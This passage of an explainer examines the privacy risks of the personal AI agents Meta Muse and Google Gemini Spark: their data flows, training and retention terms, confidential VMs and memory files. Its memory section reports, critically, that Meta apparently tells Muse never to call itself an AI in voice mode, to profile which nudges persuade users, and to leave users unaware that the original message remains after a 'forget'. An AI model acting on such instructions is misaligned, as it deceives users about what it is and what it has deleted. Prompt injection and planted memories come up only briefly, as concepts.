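# Privacy and security risks of personal AI agents such as Meta Muse and Google Gemini Spark

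## What are personal AI agents, and what do Muse and Gemini Spark do?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks for one person, using that person's accounts and data. It can search a mailbox, check a calendar, fill in a web form and pay for an online order. Google unveiled one such agent, Gemini Spark, in May 2026. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched its own, Muse, in September.

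In *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, an explainer in the Indian newspaper Business Standard (12 November 2026), Harsh Shivam defined a personal agent as a system that understands a user's objective, plans the steps towards it and uses connected applications to complete them. It may also draw on the user's preferences, schedule and earlier instructions. Shivam distinguished these products from the agents that companies use for a single function, such as processing invoices, because a personal agent works across everything its user does online. He raised concerns about what that much access means for privacy, security and how much control users should hand over. These concerns are hard to separate in practice. For example, letting an agent send email without asking is a choice about control, but it also affects how much damage a security failure can do.

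### How an agent works

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a mailbox on its own, so developers wrap it in ordinary software and give it a list of tools for tasks such as searching mail, reading the calendar, loading a web page and sending a message. Each tool has a short written description.

The agent then works in a loop. The software passes the model the user's request and context such as the date, the list of tools and notes from earlier conversations. The model replies with either a message for the user or a call to one of the tools, such as a mailbox search for "flight confirmation". The software runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model rereads the longer text and picks the next step. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer, the software reaches a limit set by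 the developer, or the next step needs the user's consent.

Business Standard gives the example of an agent that prepares for a business trip. On the first pass, the model might retrieve the flight times from the airline's confirmation email. On the second, it checks the calendar for those days and finds a meeting that starts an hour after landing. It then searches for transport quick enough to make the meeting, and on the last pass it produces a schedule. The user gave one instruction and opened none of these applications. Because nobody wrote the sequence of steps beforehand, an agent can handle a task that its developer never thought of, but the developer also cannot list in advance everything the agent will do.

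Everything the model reads during the loop goes into the same text, so an email from a stranger appears alongside the user's request. The model has no fully reliable way to tell which of the two it should follow. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in content that an agent reads.

Many agents also load a file of standing instructions each time they run. *Your AI agent will run your errands* describes files with names such as soul.md and agents.md, which set out how the agent should behave and what it must not do without asking first, "if all works well". The caveat is fair because the model processes these rules as text and can fail to follow them. A limit in the surrounding software is more reliable because it applies whatever the model produces.

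A conventional chatbot can draft a complaint to an airline, but the user has to read the draft, paste it into an email and send it, and can catch a mistake at any of those steps. Older voice assistants could act, but they have generally relied on predefined commands and supported integrations, as Business Standard notes. Such an assistant can't arrange to return a parcel to a shop if its maker has no arrangement with that shop. An agent can open the shop's website, look for the returns page and try to arrange the return.

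Conversational assistants and agents are already becoming harder to tell apart. Google's *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* presents a voice mode in which people search, summarise, archive or delete email by speaking. Google says they should not have to guess whether a task needs Spark or a quick inbox search. This is convenient, but it also makes it harder to notice when a conversation turns into an action.

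### What gives an agent access

A connector is a link that lets the agent read from or act in an outside service such as Gmail, a bank or Instagram. The user typically sets one up by signing in to the service and agreeing to a set of permissions. Read access lets the agent see data, and write access lets it change or send things. An agent with write access to a mailbox can answer messages in the user's name or delete them. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, people choose whether Muse only reads their mail or can also send on their behalf. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that users can also limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time.

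A phone or computer can also grant an app permission to read notifications or the screen, and the app may then see messages from services the user never connected to it.

An agent with its own web browser does not need a connector. Meta's arrangements with British retailers include both routes. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta expands Muse to the U.K* that customers of some partners can link their accounts so that Muse can reorder their usual shopping, while with other partners Muse navigates the public website. The browser route does not depend on the website's cooperation, and some businesses object to it. Axios reported that the restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

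Memory is what the agent keeps from one conversation to the next, usually as text that the software stores and later feeds back into the loop. It lets Muse act on a detail that a person mentioned only once. In Meta's example, Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations to a dinner party.

Muse and Spark both run on virtual machines (VMs) in their makers' data centres, so they can continue a task after the user's phone has locked. A VM is a computer simulated in software and isolated from others on the same hardware. This isolation separates one user's agent from another's, but it does not by itself prevent the company that owns the hardware from accessing the agent.

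End-to-end encryption aims to prevent the company that carries a message from reading it. The sender's device scrambles the message, and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. AI agents complicate this because a model needs readable text, so the message has to be readable wherever the agent runs. An agent in a company's cloud therefore becomes one of the "ends". To address this, Meta has proposed Muse Confidential VM, a version promised for later in 2026 that would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds.

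### Muse

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, on iPhones, Android phones and the web. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. It runs on a model called Muse Spark, which is unrelated to Google's Gemini Spark.

Meta says Muse can send an email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate, and take on longer projects such as selling a car for more or adjusting a training plan as the user's life changes. It keeps working after the user closes the app and checks back with the user when something changes or when it needs approval, for example before it sends an email or makes a purchase. It pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number for each purchase. Each user's agent runs in Muse Secure VM, a cloud machine that Meta assigns to that user, and a separate program, Sentinel, controls what the machine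 sends to the internet.

Muse has a free tier and two subscriptions, at $20 and $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should cover what the vast majority of users need and that the subscriptions help pay for the computing that heavy users use. Muse has no advertising, though Wang said Meta was looking at commerce as a source of revenue. The free tier matters for the risks because it lets people who would never pay for an agent use one with access to their private accounts.

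According to Hutchinson, Muse was available in Canada, Japan, Singapore and Australia by late November, and Meta launched it in the United Kingdom on 24 November after working with the Competition and Markets Authority, the consumer regulator, on its terms and conditions. Faisal (2026) reported in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* that British users must be at least 18. Meta announced the European Union launch on 7 December in *Meet Muse* (2026), which included a ski weekend in the French Alps among the suggested uses.

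Figures for its use need some care, because they measure different things:

- On 1 October, Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*, reported the two numbers in that headline and added, citing Yahoo Finance and data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, that only 23 apps had ever reported that level of uptake.
- On 21 October, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, as Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported.
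- By 9 November the total for those two countries had passed 11 million users, according to Ingham (2026), in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*.

Accounts are free to open and still count after their owners lose interest. Downloads probably understate Muse's reach, because people can use it through WhatsApp or a browser without downloading the app. The figure of 3 million weekly users is the closest of these to the number of people whose affairs the agent was handling, but it predates the launches in Britain, Australia and the EU.

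### Gemini Spark

Google unveiled Spark on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference. Android Authority reported that at launch Spark ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash and worked closely with Workspace, Google's office applications, including Gmail, Docs and Slides. Users can set recurring tasks, or triggers that start a task when something happens. They can also teach Spark a "skill", a procedure it can repeat. Gizmodo mentions one that sends a digest of events to the relevant contacts.

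Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), the announcement for Australia, gives the example of a parent whose agent sorts through school emails so that no permission slip goes missing. Spark does this in the background on Google's cloud, even with the laptop closed, and connects to Gmail, Docs and Sheets with "zero setup required". Unlike Muse users, who have to decide to connect a mailbox, Spark users already have their mail with Google and may never go through the sign-in step that would prompt them to think about permissions.

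The list of things Spark can reach grew almost weekly over the summer. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), the company's running log of changes, records these additions among others:

- 29 June: the note and task apps Google Keep and Google Tasks, and "custom" apps, which users connect by entering the address of a server that follows the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to tools.
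- 30 June: schedules and skills in the Gemini app for Mac.
- 1 July: Canva (graphic design), Instacart (groceries) and OpenTable (restaurant bookings).
- 7 July: Dropbox (file storage) and Zillow (property listings).
- 14 July: editing of shared documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and the ability to direct the Gemini app on a Mac from another device.

The custom apps and the shared documents deserve the most attention. Custom apps let a user connect the agent to services that Google did not build, and write access to shared documents means Spark can change files that other people rely on. On the Mac, Spark also handles local files. Google's *Gemini Spark updates* gives the example of sorting every PDF in the Downloads folder. Android Authority reported that, as of May, Google planned to add purchases within months, with the user approving high-stakes actions.

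Google has announced Spark only for subscribers to its paid AI plans. The first users outside a group of testers were American subscribers aged 18 and over on the top plan, AI Ultra, according to Duke University (2026). By mid-July, Google was extending Spark to subscribers on the cheaper AI Pro plan in the United States, and to Ultra subscribers wherever it offers the Gemini apps, except in the European Economic Area, Nigeria, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Australian Pro subscribers followed over the next few weeks. In May, Digital Applied (2026) listed Pro at $19.99 a month and Ultra at $100 or $200. If those prices held, the lowest monthly price for access to Spark in the United States fell from $100 to about $20 in two months.

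Spark had apparently still not launched in Britain by late November. In *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK*, Clifton (2026) called Muse the first AI agent product from a Big Tech company to launch there.

### Other agents

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July 2026 to help office workers automate presentations and other multistep tasks (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*). Anthropic's Claude Cowork is also mainly a tool for work, and companies give it increasingly autonomous tasks. Apple builds its AI features, called Apple Intelligence, into the operating systems of its phones and computers. Samsung does something similar on its phones with Galaxy AI.

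OpenClaw, created by the programmer Peter Steinberger, is open-source software that people run on their own hardware or on a cheap rented server. MK describes an IT consultant in Bengaluru, Danny John Kurian, whose OpenClaw setup tracks when his groceries expire, summarises the previous day's important emails and vacuums chosen rooms of his home. No single company sets the limits on such a system, so the owner controls where the files are stored and must secure them.

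Meta's ambitions focus more on home life than those of the others in the group. Osmonbekov quotes an August essay in which Zuckerberg describes an agent that monitors his sleep, watches him train and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. Muse as launched is much more modest, but the essay gives an idea of the data Meta would like a later version to handle.

### Why one agent carries more risk than separate apps

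People already keep their email, calendar, photos and shopping accounts in apps that can leak. An agent adds to the risk partly by combining data from separate apps. For example, an airline's email gives the dates of a holiday, the calendar shows that the rest of the family is away the same week, and the grocery account holds the home address. None of these is very sensitive alone, but together they show when and where a house will be empty. In Meta's dinner party example, Muse also combines data, using a recipe video the user saved on Instagram, a shopping list and the diets of several friends, which can reveal a person's religion or an illness.

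How much of this joining of data is new depends on the company. Google has long held its users' email, photos, searches and viewing history, so an agent adds little to what it collects. But the agent can answer questions across records that are stored in several places, and an intruder who gained control of it could find in a minute what would otherwise take hours of searching. The change is larger at Meta, because a user who connects a mailbox brings into Meta's data centres correspondence that the company did not have before. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* discusses this alongside Meta's behavioural advertising business, the largest in the world, and its promise that nothing people tell Muse will reach the ad systems.

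The agent can also act across the apps it connects. Someone who uses five separate apps usually has to move documents between them by hand. An agent with read and write access to all five can move data along twenty possible routes (five sources, each with four destinations), even while its owner is asleep. If it misreads an instruction, it can send an email or empty a folder, whereas a chatbot would just write a bad paragraph. Axios noted that agents had already deleted data by mistake in the months before Muse's launch.

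An agent may handle passwords and card numbers more safely than its owner in some respects. People reuse passwords and type card numbers into doubtful websites, whereas Meta says Muse uses stored passwords without seeing them and pays with a card number that works once. These measures do much less to protect the content of accounts, since an agent can still read every message in a mailbox without seeing its password.

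A user can lower the risk by connecting fewer services or refusing write access, but this makes the agent less useful to about the same degree. For example, an agent that can read a flight confirmation but not the user's calendar cannot spot a meeting scheduled for an hour after landing.

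## What personal data do the agents collect, and who can see it?

An agent connected to a mailbox can read every message in it, but the agent's maker does not necessarily receive or keep them all. How much the maker receives and keeps depends on what the agent looks up for each task, where the model runs and what the company's terms allow. The business trip in the Business Standard explainer is a useful example because it involves an email, a calendar and an outside website.

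### One request, step by step

The user starts by asking the agent to prepare for the trip. Muse's apps connect directly to the user's Muse Secure VM. Tarek Sheasha, a vice-president in Meta's AI division, calls this VM the "system of record for everything you put in Muse" in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026). A request to Spark goes to Google's servers and is saved in the user's Gemini history. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying questions and answers, Spark works only while Keep Activity, the setting that saves this history, is on.

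The agent then searches the mailbox for the flight. An airline's confirmation usually includes the passenger's name, a booking reference and the price. The search may also find other messages that mention the flight, such as a colleague's note about the reason for the trip. Muse brings what it finds from the mail provider into the VM. With Spark and a Gmail account, the messages stay with Google but pass from Gmail into Gemini, and Google has different rules for the two.

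Next, the model has to process the text, which is when data leaves the Muse VM. Sheasha writes that Muse sends out "limited data" when necessary for inference (running the model) and telemetry (usually technical records such as errors and response times). *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), from the Japanese technology site XenoSpectrum, compared Meta's description with an independent look at a running Muse machine, which had two virtual processors, about 8 GB of memory and 100 GB of storage. That is about as much memory as a basic laptop has, and far too little for a leading AI model. XenoSpectrum explains that the figures describe the agent's workspace, and that both the model and the browser may run outside the user's VM.

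"Limited" is therefore hard to interpret. To work out the arrival time, the model must receive the part of the email that states it. Because the model rereads the growing text at each step, the same email may leave the VM several times during one task. Separate safety models also check the main model's inputs and outputs for threats such as prompt injection. With Spark, all of this happens on Google's systems, and Google lists the model's "thinking steps" among the information it collects.

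The calendar adds the meeting's title, location and probably the names of the attendees. The agent also handles these attendees' data, even though some of them may never have used either product.

To find transport, the agent has to use outside websites. It must give a taxi company's site at least the airport, time and destination, plus a name and phone number to make a booking. Google warns in *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* that Spark can share names, contact details, files and preferences with websites, and that it can choose which sites to visit. If Spark works through the user's Chrome browser, it can reach every site where the user is signed in. With permission, it can also use saved passwords, according to Google's *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*. Muse's outgoing traffic passes through Sentinel, which can block a transfer but cannot recall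 data that a website has already received.

Finally, the agent writes the schedule. Muse can save it as a file on the VM, where files are kept even though the same VM does not run continuously, according to XenoSpectrum. Spark saves its version in the user's Gemini history. It may also leave notes and code on what Google calls a remote computer, and sign-in cookies in a remote browser. The airline, the mail provider and the agent's maker now all have the flight details, and a taxi company that the user did not choose may have some of them too.

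### What Meta's terms allow

Meta can use people's interactions with Muse to train its AI models unless they opt out. Meta mentioned the opt-out in its launch announcement on 8 September 2026, and Axios reported the same day that training is allowed by default. Many people never change a default, so the default probably matters more than the existence of the opt-out. Opting out does not stop data from leaving the VM, because the model still has to process the text to do the task.

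What counts as an interaction is less clear. Axios wrote that Meta can by default use "queries made to one of Meta's models". Taken literally, that would cover the text of the airline's email as well as what the user typed, since a query about the trip contains both. Someone who wants to keep their correspondence out of training is safer assuming that the default includes it.

Meta did not say in its announcement whether it removes identifying details before training, or whether employees or contractors read any of the material. Removing names would help, but a message about a named company's sales meeting in Lyon on a particular morning could still identify the traveller to any colleague who saw it.

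Meta makes a more definite promise about advertising, saying that Muse does not share "a person's conversations or the data in their VM" with Meta's ad systems. This rules out the most obvious misuse, in which a user discusses a medical appointment with Muse and then sees ads for treatments on Instagram. It does not clearly cover what happens after Muse acts on an outside website. Many online shops report purchases to Meta so that it can measure its advertising, and a purchase Muse made at one of them could reach Meta's ad systems.

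Meta gave no fixed retention period in the announcement. Users can disconnect a service or tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned. Neither step would necessarily remove text that Meta had already used for training, since companies generally cannot delete one person's data from a trained model.

### What Google's terms allow

Google's terms are much more detailed and in some ways less favourable to the user. The main notice is dated 29 June 2026, and the questions and answers, which include a section on Spark, are dated 10 August.

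Someone who uses Gemini only as a chatbot can turn Keep Activity off. Google then keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train its models on them, unless the person sends feedback. But turning the setting off also makes Spark unavailable and disconnects Gemini from Gmail and the rest of Google Workspace. Spark users therefore have to accept that Google may use their activity to train its models, whereas Muse users can apparently opt out of training and keep the agent.

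Google deletes saved activity after 18 months by default. Users can change this to 3 or 36 months, choose to keep their activity indefinitely, or delete it themselves at any time. But if a human reviewer has seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history.

The reviewers include staff of outside contractors. They look at a subset of chats, judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to contractors, but the traveller's name may still be in the text of the flight confirmation.

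Google tells people not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. This advice works better for a chatbot, where the user decides what to type, than for an agent. When someone asks Spark to prepare a trip, they type one sentence and Spark selects which emails to open. They may not find out that a confidential message has entered the conversation until they read the result, if at all.

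The Gemini mobile apps also collect information from the phone, which can include call and message logs, contacts, the list of installed apps and what is on the screen. For location, Google stores only a general area, which covers more than three square kilometres and has at least 1,000 users. But if the finished schedule includes a hotel's address, that address stays in the saved chat.

Deleting data from Spark takes several steps. Users can clear the remote browser and remote computer in Spark's settings or by turning Spark off, but the chats, tasks and any files that Spark created or changed remain. Disconnecting Gmail does not remove what Gemini has already saved from it. Google says that deleting an email in Gmail may take days to affect Gemini.

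#### Does Google train its models on Gmail?

Google has repeatedly said that it does not train AI with Gmail data. Thurrott's *Google Reiterates That It Will Not Train AI With Your Gmail Data* describes one such statement, in which Google said that Gemini carries out isolated tasks in Gmail, such as summarising a long message. In *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, Google says it does not use Workspace data to train models outside Workspace without permission, and that the Gemini features inside Gmail and Docs do not use people's content for training.

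Spark, however, belongs to the separate Gemini app. On the same page, Google warns personal account holders that it may train on Workspace data they share with that app for Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that personalises Gemini with data from other Google services. Spark can use Personal Intelligence in its tasks. PC Gamer quoted Google's support pages, which describe the training material as "summaries, excerpts, generated media, and inferences" from the emails and files that Gemini used to answer a request.

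Although these statements are consistent, "we do not train on your Gmail" is likely to mislead a Spark user. Google does not put whole mailboxes into its training data, but an excerpt from the flight confirmation may go in when Spark uses it. The confirmation is short and consists mostly of a name, some dates and a booking number, so an excerpt could contain nearly all the important information.

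Employer-provided accounts have stronger protection. Google says that nobody reviews their content without permission, and that it does not train generative models on that content outside the organisation. These protections would not cover a flight confirmation sent to a business traveller's personal Gmail address.

Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show people ads and will "clearly communicate" any change to this. But when someone adds a product to their Google cart from Gemini, Google saves the cart and order data to Google Wallet, where it may use them for ads, depending on the person's settings.

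The table compares the terms for personal accounts.

| | Muse (launch terms, 8 September 2026) | Gemini Spark (terms of 29 June and 10 August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Meta may use interactions by default | Google may use saved activity, including excerpts and summaries of emails |
| Opting out | Users can opt out | Users have to turn off Keep Activity, which makes Spark unavailable |
| Human review | Meta did not address this in its announcement | Reviewers, including contractors, read a subset of chats |
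| Identifying details | Meta did not address this in its announcement | Google disconnects chats from the account before contractors see them |
| Retention | Meta gave no fixed period; users can tell Muse to forget things | 18 months by default; up to three years for reviewed chats |
| Advertising | Meta does not share conversations or VM data with its ad systems | Google does not use chats for ads, but may use shopping data |

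Google looks worse in several rows partly because it has disclosed more. The two Meta entries on human review and identifying details reflect gaps in what the company disclosed at launch, so they are not evidence of stronger privacy protections.

### A company that may not look and a company that cannot

David Singleton, a vice-president of engineering at Meta's AI division, told Wired that Meta's policies do not allow it to look inside users' VMs but it technically could, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). This is because whoever controls the physical machine in an ordinary cloud system can generally read the memory and storage of the VMs on it.

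A policy still has some value. A company can restrict which employees can see the data, record what they do and dismiss those who break the rules. It also risks legal and commercial consequences if it breaks a public promise. That may be enough protection for most people's travel plans.

But a policy depends on people continuing to follow it. An employee might ignore it, or an intruder might steal the credentials of someone with access. The company can also change the policy, as Google's sentence about advertising openly allows. A court can order a company to hand over data it can read, and Google says it processes Gemini information to comply with legal process and enforceable government requests. A company that cannot read the data has much less to hand over, and new management cannot simply decide to start using what the company already holds.

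Singleton's assurance also covers only data inside the VM. Muse sends text out of the VM for the model to process, and Meta can use that text for training by default. A rule against opening users' VMs therefore does not settle whether anyone at Meta reads the queries. Spark users lack even this kind of rule for some of their data, because Google's terms expressly allow people to read some chats.

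### What Muse Confidential VM would change

Meta plans to address the problem Singleton described with Muse Confidential VM, a version in which only the user holds the key. Meta says the encryption will cover conversations as well as stored data, "so not even Meta can access it". SiliconANGLE reported that each VM would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer where the processor encrypts the memory of running software. The computer's owner can switch it off but should not be able to read the data in the protected part.

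Such systems usually also let the user's device check the software before releasing the key. The processor produces a cryptographic fingerprint, called a measurement, of the program it has loaded, and the device compares this with the fingerprint it expects. Without this check, the operator could load a modified program that copied the data out once the key arrived. The check is particularly important for an agent because it has to work while its owner's phone is locked, and the protected machine would presumably have to keep a usable key in memory during that time.

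Meta has already built a system that uses trusted execution environments to run AI features, such as summaries, on encrypted WhatsApp messages. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of that system by the security firm Trail of Bits. Before launch, the auditors found several vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy Meta was promising, and Meta fixed all of them. Trail of Bits concluded that any input the system fails to measure, and any missing check, can become a weakness. Meta deserves credit for letting outsiders examine the system and publish what they found. The audit also suggests that outside experts would need to test the claim that "not even Meta can access it" each time the software changed.

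If Muse's VM is encrypted but the model still runs on an ordinary server, Meta could read the flight confirmation there. The WhatsApp system shows that Meta can run models inside protected hardware, and Confidential VM would need something similar to protect conversations as promised. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) argues that existing confidential VMs are a poor fit for agents because they protect individual programs but do not establish trust between the different parties an agent deals with, or extend the isolation to accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models.

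Even if it worked perfectly, Confidential VM would hide data only from Meta and from anyone who broke into Meta's computers. Google would still hold the original flight confirmation if it arrived through Gmail, and the taxi company would still receive the booking. Meta could probably still see when a VM was active and how much data it sent. Encryption also wouldn't stop the agent from emailing a private document to the wrong person, because the agent has to read the document to do its work.

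Meta said in September that Confidential VM would arrive "later this year", but it had apparently not done so by early December 2026. It may not be the default, since Mark Zuckerberg described it as a higher level of security "for those who want it", according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). If people have to opt in, most Muse users will probably stay on machines that Meta can access.

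### The case against collecting so much

Some critics object to how much data Muse collects. *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, published on 2 October 2026 by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, reported that many people suspected Muse was another way for Meta to gather personal data. In it, Calli Schroeder wrote that Meta markets Muse to "collect as much data as possible", then crossed out the phrase and replaced it with the official purpose of assisting users.

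Schroeder also objected to the word "agent", which may suggest that the software has a duty to act in its user's best interest, though it has none. A lawyer who reads a client's letters generally owes the client confidentiality and loyalty, and people share more with a lawyer because of that. Muse requests similar access but gives its users a set of company terms instead of those duties.

SiliconANGLE noted that Muse needs to connect to email, calendars, finances, health and fitness apps and smart homes, which together reveal far more than Facebook or Instagram do. In September, Zuckerberg announced a keychain-sized device for using Muse without a phone.

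Other critics cite Meta's record or the risk of an attack. Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant quoted by ABC News, wrote that he "would not trust Meta with this level of access", citing what he called its problematic history of protecting user data. Patrick Wardle, who co-founded a nonprofit that works on the security of Apple devices, advised people not to install Muse. He was concerned that malware on a user's own device could exploit the access Muse needs and hijack the person's "digital life", a risk that changes to Meta's privacy terms would not remove.

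Meta responds that users decide what to connect to Muse. In a Facebook video, Zuckerberg said the company designed it "from the ground up for privacy and security". He pointed to the separate store for passwords and card numbers, and to the coming version that Meta cannot read. Meta also cites its promise to keep Muse data away from its ad systems.

This answers part of the criticism. Meta's promise on advertising is specific enough that breaking it would be serious, and EPIC's argument does not show that Meta has broken it. An agent also has to read a lot of personal data to be useful, so the volume alone does not prove a hidden motive. But the password store does not protect the contents of the mailbox, and data can be valuable to Meta without reaching an advertiser. Records of how people use an agent with their own accounts are useful for training the next model, and few companies have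 them on this scale.

EPIC's criticism is most persuasive on the training default. Muse has to read the flight confirmation to prepare a business trip, but Meta does not need to keep the text for training. Meta could ask users to opt in, and Muse would work the same for users who declined.

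## What do the agents remember about users and the people around them?

A personal agent has to keep some of what it reads, whether or not its maker also trains models on that data. The agent's language model does not change as a person uses it, so it retains nothing from one conversation to the next. If a user mentions in March that her brother cannot eat nuts, the agent can use this information in June only if its software saved a note of it.

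### How an agent keeps memories

Developers usually have the model write notes instead of loading every past conversation, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and longer inputs cost more to process. After a conversation, or on a schedule, the model rereads recent material and writes down what seems worth keeping. It then merges the new notes with the old ones, for example by replacing the user's address after a move. When the user starts another task, the software loads a few files that it includes every time and searches the remaining notes for relevant ones, often by comparing their meaning with that of the request.

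An agent's notes can reveal more than the messages they are based on. An agent might summarize forty emails between two brothers about a loan as "tense with his brother about money", which neither of them wrote. An intruder could read that line much faster than the emails. If the model misunderstood the emails, the mistake carries over into later tasks. An attacker who plants a false note can also influence later tasks.

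### What Meta instructs Muse to write down

In early October 2026, WIRED and Time published separate findings about the instructions that Meta gives Muse. WIRED relied on prompts that Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, had extracted from Muse. According to Time's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), the instructions are in files and session logs that users can open through Muse's file browser. Users can also ask Muse to export its files, and Meta has described this access as intentional.

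Meta instructs Muse to maintain "a page for every person in the user's life". Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), which summarises the WIRED article, lists these people as family, partners, friends, colleagues, collaborators and people the user follows. A page may start "sparse" and fill up over time. Its headings include Facts, History, The relationship, In common, Open Threads and Strengthening. Muse records where someone lives, what they do, their birthday, past trips and resolved conflicts. It also notes how close they are to the user, how the two interact and what the relationship appears to need. Under Strengthening, it suggests conversation starters, dates to remember and ways to offer support.

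Time reported that Muse updates these pages every hour from the chats, messages and emails it has read. The pages can include how people met, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in a social group. Someone can become the subject of a page just by sending the user an email.

A good human assistant would remember much of this too. Meta also tells Muse to rely only on the evidence it has and to treat an invented detail as worse than a blank page. This is a sensible rule because language models sometimes present false information as fact. But the rule still allows inferences, such as what a friendship "appears to need", which is a judgement even if every email behind it is real. Carissa Véliz of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, quoted by Tech Times UK, was concerned about what AI systems infer about people "correctly or incorrectly" and what they can piece together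 from other sources.

Muse also analyses the day's conversations every night to learn about its user. Meta instructs it to infer the user's goals, including those they "have not said out loud". It works out which kinds of prompts the user responds to. Time found a sample note in one of Muse's prompts: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." The note does not describe a real person, but it indicates the kind of note Meta wants.

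Such a note could help Muse send reminders when its user is likely to read them. It would be just as useful for persuading that user to buy something, and Meta has said it is looking at commerce as a source of revenue for Muse. Neither investigation reported that Meta uses the notes this way. The concern is that the notes exist and that only company policy determines how they are used later.

Other instructions are likely to affect how much people tell Muse. Meta directs it to "strengthen your relationship" with users by noticing inside jokes and memorable phrasing. "You are not a chatbot," one instruction reads. "You are becoming someone." In voice mode, Muse must never call itself an AI or mention that it lacks emotions. *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Joshi's reaction: "they're trying to know you like a friend, which is honestly pretty creepy".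 People tend to confide more in a friend than in office software, and anything they tell Muse can go into the files.

### Shared lessons and Meta's replies

Meta says no other person's agent can access a user's VM. But Time found an instruction that begins "Muse agents across many VMs teach each other through shared lessons". An agent might learn, for example, when its nudges are most persuasive. Meta directs agents to remove names and other identifying information before sharing lessons.

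A Meta spokesperson told Time that what the agents learn is de-identified and used to improve the overall product, "rather than being shared directly between individual VMs". This is compatible with the instruction if the lessons go to Meta, which then uses them to change how every Muse agent behaves. A lesson about the timing of reminders probably identifies nobody, but one about handling a custody dispute in a small town might identify the people involved, even without names. The agent that decides what to remove is a language model and can make mistakes. Encrypting the VM would not by itself stop identifying details from getting out, because the agent would write the lesson inside the VM and then send it out.

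Meta did not dispute Time's findings. It gave these replies:

- On the dossiers, the spokesperson wrote that Muse remembers what matters most to the user, "including information about others that you choose to share", so that it can be a helpful assistant.
- On control, the spokesperson said that each person decides how much access Muse gets and can always tell it to "forget" specific things.
- On secrecy, Meta's David Singleton wrote on X: "We want you to be able to see the markdown files Muse writes". (Markdown is plain text with simple formatting marks.) He invited users to explore the internals of the system as well.

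Singleton's point is a good one because a user can open a person page, read what Muse has inferred and find mistakes, which few companies allow for the profiles they build. Outsiders could examine the instructions only because Meta left them readable. But Time doubted that most users know the files exist, and people who do not use Muse cannot open the pages about themselves.

The phrase "choose to share" is less convincing. It fits a user who types that her brother is allergic to nuts, but it does not really fit a user who connects a mailbox with ten years of correspondence, because she has not chosen the individual facts that Muse takes from it. Her brother has not chosen to share his information in either case.

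### What "forget" erases

When a user tells Muse to forget something, the request applies to what Muse has learned. According to Time, it does not necessarily erase the message in which the user mentioned it. Meta instructs Muse not to tell users that their original messages may remain visible in the chat, and not to "frame that as something Muse failed to erase".

Part of this may have an innocent reason, since the chat is the user's own record and many people would be annoyed if an assistant deleted pieces of it. That is a reason to explain the difference between a note and a message, but Meta has told Muse to avoid explaining it. Someone who asks Muse to forget a miscarriage will probably assume that the information is gone.

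A fact deleted from an agent's notes can still exist in several other places. If it came from an email, the email is still in the mailbox, and an agent that rereads the mailbox could learn the fact again unless the software keeps a record of what to leave out. The fact may also have contributed to a shared lesson or to training data. Users can open the relevant file to check whether a note is gone, and they can disconnect the mailbox to stop Muse from reading it again. For the average user, deleting both the note and its source is safest.

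### What Gemini Spark remembers

Google describes Gemini's memory in more general terms. Part of it consists of instructions that users write, such as "Remember that I don't own a car", an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. These instructions stay until the user deletes them, and users can find and edit them in the settings.

A separate setting called Memory lets Gemini draw "personalized insights" from a person's past chats. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from those chats. To stop Gemini from personalising its answers with something from a past chat, the user deletes the whole chat. Unlike Muse's command, this also removes the original message, but the user has to work out which chat contains the information. People can also use a temporary chat for anything they do not want Gemini to remember.

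Spark also leaves notes and code on its remote computer, which Google says can include sensitive data from connected apps. It is unclear whether Spark keeps notes on each of a user's contacts, as Muse does. Google says that when people downgrade or cancel their subscription, it retains their data and pauses their schedules in case they return, so cancelling does not delete these files.

Google also lets users import chats and memories from other AI services into Gemini. It saves this material with their Gemini activity and may train its models on it. Users can therefore quickly give Google a profile built up over a year with another company, including anything it contains about their friends and family.

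### People who never signed up

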